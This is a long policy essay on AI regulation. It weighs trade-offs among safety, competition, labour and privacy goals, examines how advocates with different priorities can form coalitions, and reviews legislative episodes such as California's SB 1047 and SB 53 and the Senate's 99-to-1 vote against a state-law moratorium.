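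### The capability limits that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

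Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures for loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. But Kaplan saw three drawbacks to limiting loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game, and limiting it would push laboratories to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could make their models more capable without breaching the limit.

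The proposal is also unfinished. Constantin notes that it names no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules.

The legal status of common limits depends on whether laboratories adopt them separately or by agreement. Kaplan says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories adopt them individually, whereas Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree. Separate decisions are much safer under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Still, if one company publicly invited its rivals to adopt a limit and they all did so within a month, a plaintiff could argue that they had in effect agreed.

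The effect on competition is harder to predict than critics of the exemption imply. A limit that binds only the most advanced laboratories gives smaller ones time to catch up, rather than protecting the leaders from competition. But a smaller laboratory that has not accepted the limit can also overtake the leaders, in which case the limit has only changed who is in front. The published loss curves also have mixed effects. Companies need information to verify each other's restraint, but in the race model, information makes things worse as long as no one is bound to be careful.

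### Rules that weigh more on small firms

Anyone who wants to start an AI company has to pay for lawyers, tests and paperwork before earning anything. Suppose that complying with a licensing law costs a small developer $1 million a year and a large one $10 million. If the small developer has annual revenue of $5 million and the large one $5 billion, compliance costs the small developer 20% of its revenue and the large one 0.2%. If the small developer's profit margin was 15% before the law, it now loses money.

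Opponents of regulation say this is what the big laboratories want. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that the next breakthroughs are more likely to come from smaller developers without such burdens. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to similar criticism in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies, and that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026). He is right that the effect depends on the rules, but that doesn't show that Anthropic's own proposals would slow down the leading companies.

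Lawmakers usually protect small firms with a size threshold. California's SB 53 reserves its most demanding duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This protects almost every start-up, but a revenue threshold gives firms a reason to stay small. If passing it costs a firm $5 million a year and its profit margin is 10%, the firm needs another $50 million in revenue to cover that. Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by phasing in the duties.

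A more serious problem is that a small company with generous investors could train a dangerous model long before it has much revenue. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover such a company, but it would also impose the costs that the revenue threshold was meant to avoid. It would also need regular revision as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power. A government could instead pay for small developers' safety tests. That would remove most of the conflict between safety and competition, but it would require new public spending.

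Liability has a similar effect on new firms. In the earlier example of a $100 million accident, a developer with only $30 million to lose faced a total expected cost of $2.8 million. If the law required it to carry full insurance, it would have a reason to take proper care, but its cost would rise to $6 million even if the insurer made no profit. Without insurance, the public in effect subsidises the small developer by bearing part of the risk. Such a subsidy might serve competition policy, but a cash grant would be a safer way to provide it because it doesn't reward carelessness.

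Another option is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some penalties or lawsuits if it meets a published standard. This helps small firms that cannot afford a lawyer's opinion on what "reasonable care" means. But safe harbours carry the same danger as immunity for passing an audit, particularly if large companies helped to write the standard. A safe harbour that covers only fines for paperwork errors would keep most of the benefit for small firms and leave victims free to sue.

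### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. Such models are especially useful for competition policy because small firms can build on them without paying a large laboratory or fearing that it will cut them off. Researchers can also examine them without permission, and hospitals can run them without sending patients' data to another company.

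A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. When a company discovers that a model on its own servers helps people plan cyberattacks, it can change the model for every user at once, suspend suspicious accounts and keep records for investigators. But people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep the faulty version and train away its safeguards. If someone then uses it to cause harm, a court has to decide whether to blame the developer, the person who removed the safeguards or the person who used the result, and the last two may be impossible to find. Holding the developer strictly liable for all such harm would discourage most open releases, but exempting it from liability would remove one reason to test the model first.

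Staged release reduces the conflict. A developer first offers the model through its own servers, watches for misuse, and publishes the weights only if outside testers find that they would add little to what people can already do with other models. This restricts few open models, since most are far less capable than the leading ones. It works less well for new open models near the frontier, which matter most to both sides, because small firms value them for the same abilities that worry safety researchers. Testers may also miss something, and the developer can't take back the weights once they are published.

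Keeping the weights secret does not guarantee control either. Competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Just Security uses distillation campaigns against American laboratories to show how antitrust fears can stop companies from working together to defend themselves. A ban on open weights would therefore give up a large benefit to competition and provide only incomplete protection.

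### Unions on both sides of the data centre

Efforts to protect workers can also conflict with each other. In October 2026 a group of building-trades unions and businesses was campaigning for what it called "common-sense" regulation of data centres. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* presented the campaign as a sign of tension within the labour movement over AI.

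An electrician may get well-paid work from a new data centre for as long as construction lasts. A call-centre worker may lose a job to the software that runs there, and people who live nearby may worry about noise, water and their electricity bills. A union has a duty to its own members, so two unions can take opposite positions without either misunderstanding the facts.

Some of these interests are compatible. A state could require a data centre's owner to pay for new power lines, employ local workers at union rates and keep the noise down. Building workers would still have their jobs, and residents would have fewer reasons to object. But these conditions wouldn't help the call-centre worker or satisfy people who want no data centre at all. A moratorium on construction, which might also appeal to those who fear catastrophe, would immediately take work away from the electricians, and its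 benefits to others are uncertain.

Unions could narrow the gap by bargaining for a share of the gains, for example through a tax on data centres that pays for retraining. The electrician would lose a little and the call-centre worker would get something. But people who lose a career rarely regard a training course as full compensation, so policy design can reduce this conflict but not remove it.

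### Openness against privacy and security

Advocates of all four goals want more information about AI, but some of that information is about people. To catch someone using a chatbot to plan an attack, a company has to monitor conversations, including ones about people's health or marriages. An auditor checking whether a hiring program discriminates by race needs to know the applicants' race, which many employers would rather not record. An incident report that describes a suicide in enough detail to be useful may identify the family.

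Disclosure can also help attackers. A published test of an AI model's skill with pathogens shows malicious users which questions to ask, and a detailed report of a security flaw is useful to criminals until the company fixes the flaw.

Lawmakers can resolve many of these conflicts by specifying who may see which information. A regulator might get the full incident report, while the public gets a summary without names. Auditors could examine sensitive data on the employer's premises and take away only statistics. Conflicts over monitoring are harder to resolve, because a company that promises never to read private conversations gives up one of its best ways to detect misuse. It can instead use software to flag a small number of conversations for human review, but the software still processes everyone's messages and will flag some innocent people.

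Restricting access to an AI model for security reasons may damage competition. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos, a model that could find thousands of security flaws, with a consortium of selected organisations called Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software. Madhavi Singh warned that the consortium could break antitrust law and called for oversight to keep it from becoming a front for a cartel. There was good reason not to give everyone a tool for finding flaws, but the restriction gave members early use of a powerful model that their competitors did not have. A regulator could ask for published membership criteria, which would limit favouritism even if the group had to stay small.

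### Regulation's own alignment problem

In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what its designers intend. In the 2024 article *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha and colleagues argue that lawmakers face a similar difficulty. They examine four popular proposals (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and find two kinds of misalignment.

Vertical misalignment is a mismatch between a measure and the harm it is meant to prevent. A licence for developers of large models, for example, would do little to stop a landlord from rejecting tenants with a simple scoring formula. A stronger housing law might work better, even if it never mentioned AI. Horizontal misalignment is a conflict between values, as when an audit for bias needs data that a privacy rule requires companies to delete. Guha and colleagues reject proposals that promise safety, accuracy,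 privacy and freedom from bias all at once, because many such goals cannot all be met together. They add that more concrete proposals expose more of these tensions.

A policy with a long list of supporters can still have conflicts. Unions, consumer groups and safety researchers can all endorse "independent audits" while imagining different audits. The conflicts appear when someone has to specify which data auditors may see, what they must test and who pays.

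Guha and colleagues also stress that a measure has to be feasible. A licensing agency needs an agreed standard for a safe model, which researchers don't have. The definition of AI may also keep expanding until agencies are responsible for ordinary software. But Guha and colleagues do not show that the goals are incompatible in general. Even if perfect privacy conflicts with perfect fairness, a law could provide a good deal of both, and they think the federal government can reduce the misalignment by designing its measures more carefully.

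### When the total burden is too high

Opponents of regulation can argue that even if no two goals conflict, each goal brings new duties, and together these can become too expensive. Suppose a small company makes a profit of $1 million a year, and its product is worth $3 million a year to customers beyond what they pay. Seven groups of advocates each propose a duty that would cost the company $150,000 a year and prevent $250,000 of harm. Each duty is worth having by itself, and so is any pair of them. The company can afford six duties, which cost $900,000 a year. The seventh raises the total to $1.05 million, so the company closes, and customers lose a product worth $3 million a year to them because of a duty meant to prevent another $250,000 of harm.

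Each of the seven groups assessed its own proposal correctly, and checking the duties in pairs would not have revealed the problem. Advocates who judge each bill separately will therefore tend to underestimate the cost of the whole set. The burden on managers' time can grow in the same way, and a safety engineer who spends the week filling in forms has no time to fix the model.

But many of the costs overlap. If the company could answer all seven groups with one set of records and one annual inspection, each duty might cost $100,000 instead of $150,000. The total would then be $700,000, and the company would stay in business. States could also accept each other's audits, and legislatures could give reporting duties an expiry date, so that unused ones end without a campaign to repeal them.

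Coordination has limits, because some tests cannot be combined. At some point the burden of another duty outweighs its benefit, and one of the goals has to be postponed or pursued through a weaker measure. A large laboratory can take on far more duties than the company in the example before it reaches that point. The objection is therefore a good reason to spare small firms, but a much weaker reason to spare the largest ones.

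## How advocates with different priorities can cooperate

Advocates whose goal has to wait for another need a reason not to fight the bill that goes first. The case for pursuing several goals together therefore depends on its last premise, that people who rank the goals differently can act without undermining each other. They need to agree on more if they want to work together more closely.

### From restraint to a common programme

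At a minimum, advocates can stop attacking each other's goals. A group that campaigns against biased hiring software can criticise an AI testing bill without telling reporters that extinction is a fantasy, and a safety group can oppose a badly drafted labour bill without calling job losses trivial. This requires restraint, but no meetings and little trust. But it breaks down easily, because one well-known person in either camp can start a quarrel that everyone else has to respond to.

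Groups can also divide the work. A union might lobby the labour committee while a safety group drafts model tests and a legal clinic looks for plaintiffs. They need to know each other's plans, or an official may get two conflicting drafts. Each group also has to rely on the others to do their share. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht similarly recommends narrow organisations that each speak for a constituency they really represent. He cites Encode, a youth group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material, as a model.

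Supporting one shared measure takes more compromise, because the groups must agree on a text and leave out clauses that each wanted. They don't have to agree on why the measure is good.

Groups that want different bills can trade support. Suppose a testing bill is worth 5 points to a safety group and −1 to a union, while a bill on layoff notices is worth 5 to the union and −1 to the safety group. Neither group would support the other's bill on its own, but if both bills pass, each group gains 4. The votes may be months apart, so the group that wins first must keep its word when it no longer needs help. A trade can also hurt people who have no part in it. If each bill is worth −6 to small firms, the firms lose 12, which is more than the 8 the two groups gain together.

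A standing coalition with a common programme needs money, staff and a way to decide when members disagree. The groups behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* have some of this. According to Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, they wrote the text at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Its 33 principles include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain egregious harms. The endorsers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

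A negotiator can't tell from a list of 33 principles which ones to give up when a legislature offers only some of them. Humans in Control, a cross-party group founded in January 2026, is clearer about its priorities. Its principles cover jobs, responsibility for harm and AI that people cannot control, but its ultimate aim is an international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI. Members who joined because of jobs can see in advance which goal comes first, and some may leave for that reason.

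Most people who object to AI do not belong to such a coalition. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among Hollywood writers on strike, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers who write about superhuman machines. It reports a suggestion that such groups meet regularly to look for a common aim, but many people doubted they would find one.

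### Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argues that people who disagree about basic values can still make law together. They often do so through incompletely theorized agreements, in which they agree on a specific action but not on the deeper reasons for it. For example, some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, others to keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might contain a medicine, but they can all vote for the same law.

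Sunstein distinguishes this from agreement on a broad principle whose meaning people still dispute. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, for example, but they disagree about abortion. People may also agree on something in between, such as a ban on racial discrimination, while disagreeing about both the theory behind it and cases like affirmative action. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreeing on abstractions helps people write a constitution, and agreeing on particular practices helps them live under it. The philosopher John Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can unite around abstract principles.

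One of Sunstein's main examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write sentencing guidelines for judges. Some people wanted sentences to reflect what criminals deserve, but the commissioners disagreed about how to rank crimes. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence of how small changes in punishment affect crime. The commission gave up on both theories. It based its guidelines mainly on average past sentences and gave specific reasons for each departure.

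That let the commission reach a decision, but not necessarily a good one. Sunstein admits that the commission may have copied the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges. Similarly, advocates of different AI goals may all support an audit that tests for the wrong things.

Sunstein lists seven advantages of these agreements, several of which matter to advocates as much as to judges. Busy people can reach such agreements, which also leave room for opinions to change. They make defeat easier to accept too, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". For example, a safety group that loses a vote on audits does not have to concede that catastrophe is unlikely.

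One of Sunstein's examples, strict liability for some injuries, applies directly to AI. Some people support it because it is efficient, others because it shifts costs to those who can bear them, and others because they think victims have a right to compensation. Someone who supports it because it might make AI developers more careful about catastrophe can join them without changing anyone's mind.

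But Sunstein designed the theory mainly for courts, where judges have to decide many cases and lack a democratic mandate for sweeping theories. He accepts that sweeping theories have a larger place in politics, and that they influenced the New Deal and the women's movement. A campaign focused only on the wording of an audit clause is unlikely to draw large crowds. Groups may therefore do best to explain their full reasons to their own supporters and use the narrow agreement when they talk to officials together.

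### The proposal for AI policy

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea to researchers concerned with near-term and long-term AI risks. They argued that an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when people can't settle their underlying disagreement soon but share an urgent practical problem. They thought AI policy met both conditions, because nobody would soon settle how likely a catastrophe was, and the rules for a new technology are easier to influence before public opinion and business interests become fixed.

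Stix and Maas use three earlier technologies to show how unity or division affects scientists' influence:

- Nanotechnology: in 2003 the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley had a public dispute that reduced the field to a caricature. Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly.
- Recombinant DNA: when biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, some feared new infections. Scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to set common standards, and their openness encouraged an informed public debate.
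- Missile defence: early plans to put nuclear weapons under international control, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. In the 1950s and 1960s a group of technical and social scientists united against anti-missile systems, built links with officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

These cases suggest that a united field has more influence, but they are weaker evidence that people who disagree deeply can unite, because the opponents of missile defence largely agreed on what they wanted. Stix and Maas also mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is a better example because its supporters had very different philosophies. However, the declaration consists mostly of broad principles that leave hard cases open.

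Advocates worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term risks could agree on four areas of policy. Both camps could support norms for publishing research that others might misuse, whether they fear fraud today or a dangerous system later. On military AI, activists and lawyers from both camps have already worked together. Both also have reasons to fight AI-generated disinformation, since a society that can't agree on facts will handle any crisis badly. Finally, both could support protection against systems that secretly steer what people see and believe. Someone worried about the present may object to manipulation by advertisers, while someone worried about the far future may fear that one generation will use such systems to make its values permanent.

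Officials would get one set of proposals instead of two. Stix and Maas also hope the resulting rules would last longer, because they would remain applicable whether or not AI advances.

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may be brittle, because nobody has worked out how far it extends. For example, a consumer group and a safety group might both support tests before release. If a test shows that a new model is dangerous, the consumer group may be content with a published warning, whereas the safety group wants to stop the release. An agreement is also a stopgap, and groups that settle on one policy too soon may never have the discussion that would have led to a better one. A careless agreement may cover only a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas therefore advise tying agreements to concrete measures, such as a certification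 scheme with named tests.

### Who writes papers with whom

Cooperation is easier between people who already know each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the 6,442 papers that concerned either field from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined authors in the same category.

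Roytburg and Miller also found that the connections between the two fields depend on a few people. In their summary, they attribute more than 85% of these connections to 5% of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this concentration comes from the way scientific networks are built, with a few prolific authors at the centre, rather than from the quarrel between the fields.

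Chains of co-authors are a better sign of how separate the two fields are. Within five steps, they connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. That gap is real but modest. Just over half of the researchers in the network had published work that matched keywords from both fields, so many do not fit neatly into either.

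Co-authorship shows who has learned to work together, which can help a coalition find people both sides trust. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that it does not show who reads whose work. It is also a poor guide to advocacy, partly because union officials and plaintiffs' lawyers rarely publish at machine learning conferences. Co-authors may lobby for opposite bills, and researchers who have never written a paper together may sign the same declaration, as Meredith Whittaker and Yoshua Bengio did in March 2026. Measuring political cooperation would require counting advocates' joint letters, shared testimony and endorsements of each other's bills.

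### When a member gets a better offer

An opponent can try to break up a coalition by giving one member part of what it wants. Suppose a union and a safety group together support a bill that would be worth 10 units to the union if it passed. An AI company then offers the union a deal worth a guaranteed 6 units if it withdraws. A union that cares only about its expected gain will stay if the bill's chance of passing is above 60%. If the chance is 50%, staying is worth only 5 units, so the union will leave.

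The table shows how three things change the result. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change | Value of staying | Value of leaving | The union stays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10p | 6 | 0.60 |
| Breaking a public pledge costs the union 2 | 10p | 4 | 0.40 |
| Future cooperation is worth 4 | 10p + 4 | 6 | 0.20 |
| The union values its ally's gain of 10 at 30% | 13p | 6 | 0.46 |

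A pledge works only if people notice when someone breaks it and think worse of them for it. People can tell when someone breaks a promise not to make a separate deal before the final vote, but a promise "to support AI safety" is too vague for that.

Repeated campaigns help hold a coalition together because a member that leaves may lose its allies' support next time. If having allies is worth an extra 1 to the union in each later campaign, and there is always an 80% chance of another campaign, future cooperation is worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. If the chance is only 50%, future cooperation is worth 1, and the union stays only if p is above 0.5. A coalition formed for a single bill lacks this incentive. The threat of losing support also has to be credible, and allies who badly need the union next year may forgive it for leaving.

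The last row assumes that the bill fails without the union. If the safety group still had a 20% chance of winning alone, the union would need p above about 0.51, because leaving would do less harm to a goal it cares about.

Each member's decision also depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose a bill is worth 10 to each of three groups, and the company offers each group something worth 6 to leave the coalition. The bill has a 70% chance of passing if all three stay, but only 50% if one leaves. A group that trusts the others will stay, because staying is worth 7 on average. If it suspects that another group will leave, staying is worth only 5, so it will take the offer. The company can therefore break up the coalition by spreading a rumour that one group plans to leave.

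The union can still be right to leave the coalition, because it has a duty to its members and a guaranteed gain for workers is progress on one of the four goals. But the company probably made the offer only because the coalition had a chance of winning, so the other members may have helped to secure a deal that leaves them with nothing.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a more elaborate model of the same problem, in which people whom AI already harms and people whom it will harm later form one side against a common opponent. The two sides fight a series of battles. Each side has one or more parts, and larger parts win more often. A side is beaten once its losses exceed its wins by the number of parts it has.

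Suppose the opponent is five times as strong as the movement and has ten parts. If the movement is split into two halves, each half is as strong as one of the opponent's parts, so every battle is even and the movement has a 2/12 (17%) chance of winning overall. If the halves unite, the movement wins two battles in three, and its overall chance rises to 50%, even though a single defeat at the start would now finish it. Against an opponent that is no stronger than the movement, however, uniting lowers the chance from 96% to 90%, so complete unity is the best strategy only against a strong opponent.

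Uniting costs each member c now, and winning brings it b in every later period. If r is the rate at which a member discounts the future, and uniting raises the chance of victory by Δq, the member agrees to unite if

b × Δq / (eʳ − 1) > c

If b is 1 a year and the chance of victory rises by one third, a patient member who discounts the future at 5% a year will contribute up to about 6.5, while one who discounts it at 50% will contribute at most about 0.5. Members also refuse to contribute if they think victory is certain or impossible, because they expect their contribution to make no difference.

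Park and Tegmark offer a historical example in support. The packaging industry and its associates created Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter campaign that shifted responsibility for waste from companies to individuals. It divided environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted less packaging. Park and Tegmark also collect remarks by AI executives that could divide critics of AI in a similar way, but concede that the remarks do not prove intent. The model's main weakness is that it allows the movement only one kind of victory. Members may value that victory differently, and some may even prefer defeat, but none can hold out for a different victory. In practice, a union and a safety group may want different bills, however patient they are.

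### The case against broad coalitions

A coalition may hold together only because its members use the same word for different things. Critch (2023) coined the term "conflationary alliance" for this in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. "Safe AI" may mean a chatbot that never encourages self-harm, a loan program that treats applicants equally or a superhuman system that obeys people. The post *Conflationary Alliances* describes a constant tension between clarifying the word, which may show members how little they share, and leaving it vague, which prevents them from resolving their disagreement. A slogan's popularity is therefore weak evidence of support for any policy. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but many would probably disagree about what a law should forbid.

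The post recommends saying openly that members mean different things and taking each meaning seriously. Before a campaign starts, members could also separately write down what they think the bill would make a company do, so that they discover any differences before they meet the minister.

Large coalitions can also discourage people from saying unpopular things. Some people who work on catastrophic risk fear that they would stop mentioning an argument because their allies find it strange. They have particular reason to worry because some of them think only radical measures would help, such as a ban on private ownership of more than eight advanced AI chips. No legislature will pass such a measure unless its members understand the reasons for it, and a coalition that talks mostly about chatbots and jobs won't explain them. Others reply that allies also know things a small group does not, such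 as how software changes work in a warehouse. An agreement can limit the problem by covering only joint statements, so that each member can say anything else in its own name.

Politicians and reporters may attach a party label to a coalition, even one that was set up to avoid this. Humans First, an advocacy group that recruits on both left and right, has been criticised from both sides. Spitfire News criticised one of its organisers for praising an AI proposal by the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, who had suggested that a child safety bill would protect children from becoming transgender. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called the group leftists posing as populists and pointed to an organiser who had worked on climate campaigns. Alex McCoy, who leads the group's work with the left, was right to say that the fight against the AI industry makes "weird bedfellows", but critics can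 still give the group a party label. Separate conservative and progressive groups that support the same bill would give opponents less to attack than one organisation with members from both sides.

Leicht adds that if wealthy donors pay to build a movement, opponents could dismiss real public concern as the donors' work. He also expects the public to blame respectable experts for protesters' excesses. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted in the public chat forum of Pause AI, which condemned the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* disagrees, arguing that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. It points out that the climate movement grew for decades without the violence one might expect. Both sides rely mostly on examples.

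Leicht worries most that a broad movement would dilute or replace its founders' demands. Supporters rally around simple, fixed demands and may see any change as betrayal, but good safety policy has to change as the technology does. A movement built in 2023 to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would have had an unworkable demand two years later. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. More popular causes, such as general opposition to technology companies, could also take over the movement.

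McCoy told Transformer that Congress will act on AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. The public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so people who want to prevent it may need allies to be heard at all. If they do, they may have to settle for a weaker version of what they want.

*Keep the Coalition Large*, written to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, invites everyone to support a ban on superintelligence, whatever they think of AI art or military drones, and asks them not to package the ban with other issues. As a precedent, it cites the Cold War, when East and West saw each other as terrible threats but still set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. A single demand is hard to dilute, but it gives a union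 little reason to join unless its members already fear superintelligence. In the Cold War, both sides already feared nuclear war. Unions might still join in return for help with their own bills, which would keep the demands separate.

Some critics object mainly to who the ally is. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists "are the devil". Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning, supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. Someone who thinks its ideas justify neglecting the poor will see harm in anything that makes the movement more respectable. Spitfire News likewise brought up Blackburn's remarks about transgender children and questioned whether she was really holding the AI industry accountable.

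In the bargaining example, such a critic would count an ally's gain as a loss. If the union subtracted 30% of its ally's gain of 10, a joint victory would be worth only 7 to the union, and it would reject the company's offer only if p was above 0.86. Pledges could keep the union in the coalition for a while but would not change its view of the ally.

The usual reply is that supporting the same bill does not endorse everything else an ally believes. This is more convincing when two groups testify separately for an audit law, and so give each other very little, than when they form a standing coalition and share money, contacts and reputation. Sunstein also accepts limits on cooperation, and thinks it right to challenge commitments that rest on clear errors or deny the basic dignity of some human beings. A critic who believes an ally holds such commitments should refuse to join a coalition with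 it, but can still vote for a good bill that the ally supports.

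## What happened when the goals met in legislation

Advocates can easily promise to support a good bill no matter who else likes it. Since 2023, presidents, legislatures and lobby groups have tested that promise several times, and the results depended a lot on whether the advocates had to give anything up.

### Many goals in one executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave almost every group something. Developers had to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Labor Department had to write principles for employers that use AI. Biden also encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to keep AI markets competitive and asked for guidance on biased tenant screening.

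Nobody had to make concessions to get Biden's executive order on AI, because a president can sign an order alone. But a president can't create a new right to sue without Congress, so the order did little for liability, and employers could ignore most of the advice it produced about workers. The duty to report safety tests was one of the few parts that bound AI companies directly. Biden could base that duty on a 1950 law about defence production, but he had no comparable power over most private employers, so the difference need not mean that catastrophic risk had crowded out the other goals.

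Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending its provisions for all the goals at once. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up soon after the order, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Senate also tried to address many goals at once. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, invited technology executives, union leaders and civil rights advocates to a series of forums, which led to a policy roadmap but no comprehensive law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame this outcome on Schumer's decision to do much of the work in private. Open hearings might have built more public pressure, but an election year and a divided Congress also made a law harder to pass.

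### California's first and second attempts

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, mainly concerned catastrophic risk. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It also included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and small firms, which served competition policy. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill.

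Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute welcomed the bill's attempt to prevent harm before products reach the market. In ABC News' *What to know about landmark AI regulations proposed in California*, she added that the bill did not address many current risks, such as bias in software that sets workers' pay. She did not suggest that it would make such software harder to regulate.

The sponsors made concessions to the industry, including dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting when the attorney general could sue before any harm had occurred. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Less than two weeks earlier, he had signed two bills from the same session on digital replicas of performers. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which was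 allied with supporters of the vetoed bill, had sought both.

Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, a year later. It kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a computing cluster, but replaced most of the duties to prevent harm with duties to disclose. Anthropic endorsed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds the same pattern across the states up to June 2026: the strictest bills on frontier models failed, and modest ones close to what companies already did became law.

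Two weeks after signing SB 53, a safety law, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a union-backed bill on employers' use of AI to discipline and fire workers. He had also vetoed the stronger safety bill and signed the actors' bills, which suggests reluctance to impose broad duties on business more than a preference for one goal. Someone who looked only at SB 53 and SB 7 could cite them to support the distraction claim.

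### How the moratorium fell 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI. This is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, but the clause included almost no federal rules to replace them.

Republicans used a procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority but excludes clauses with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to leave their AI laws unenforced if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund for broadband and AI infrastructure.

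The clause threatened the interests of people who otherwise had little in common. Unions wanted to keep state rules on AI at work, and safety groups wanted states to remain able to pass laws on frontier models. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Many conservatives worried about children. Government Technology quotes Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, who feared that the ban would block protections against "deepfake AI child pornography". Musicians also had an interest, because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects performers' voices from unauthorised AI copies.

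Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long campaigned for children's safety online, was central to the fight. On 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.

However, an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Almost any rule that forces a company to change a product imposes some burden, so a company could have argued in court that a child-safety law failed this condition. Child-safety advocates, and Democrats led by Senator Maria Cantwell, said the exemption would therefore protect very little. Populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon also attacked the deal.

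Blackburn withdrew the next evening, saying that the wording was unacceptable to the people who most needed the protections. She then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the whole clause. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

The compromise was the sort of offer that can split a coalition. It gave advocates for children and musicians some of what they wanted, but gave nothing to workers, consumers and people worried about catastrophe for five years. The coalition survived, but this is weak evidence of solidarity, because the offer failed when child-safety advocates concluded that they would not really get what they had been offered. We don't know whether they would have accepted an exemption without loopholes.

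The final margin also overstates how much senators agreed. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, the clause had probably lost its majority, and few senators wanted to be on record defending it. A day earlier, the vote might have been close.

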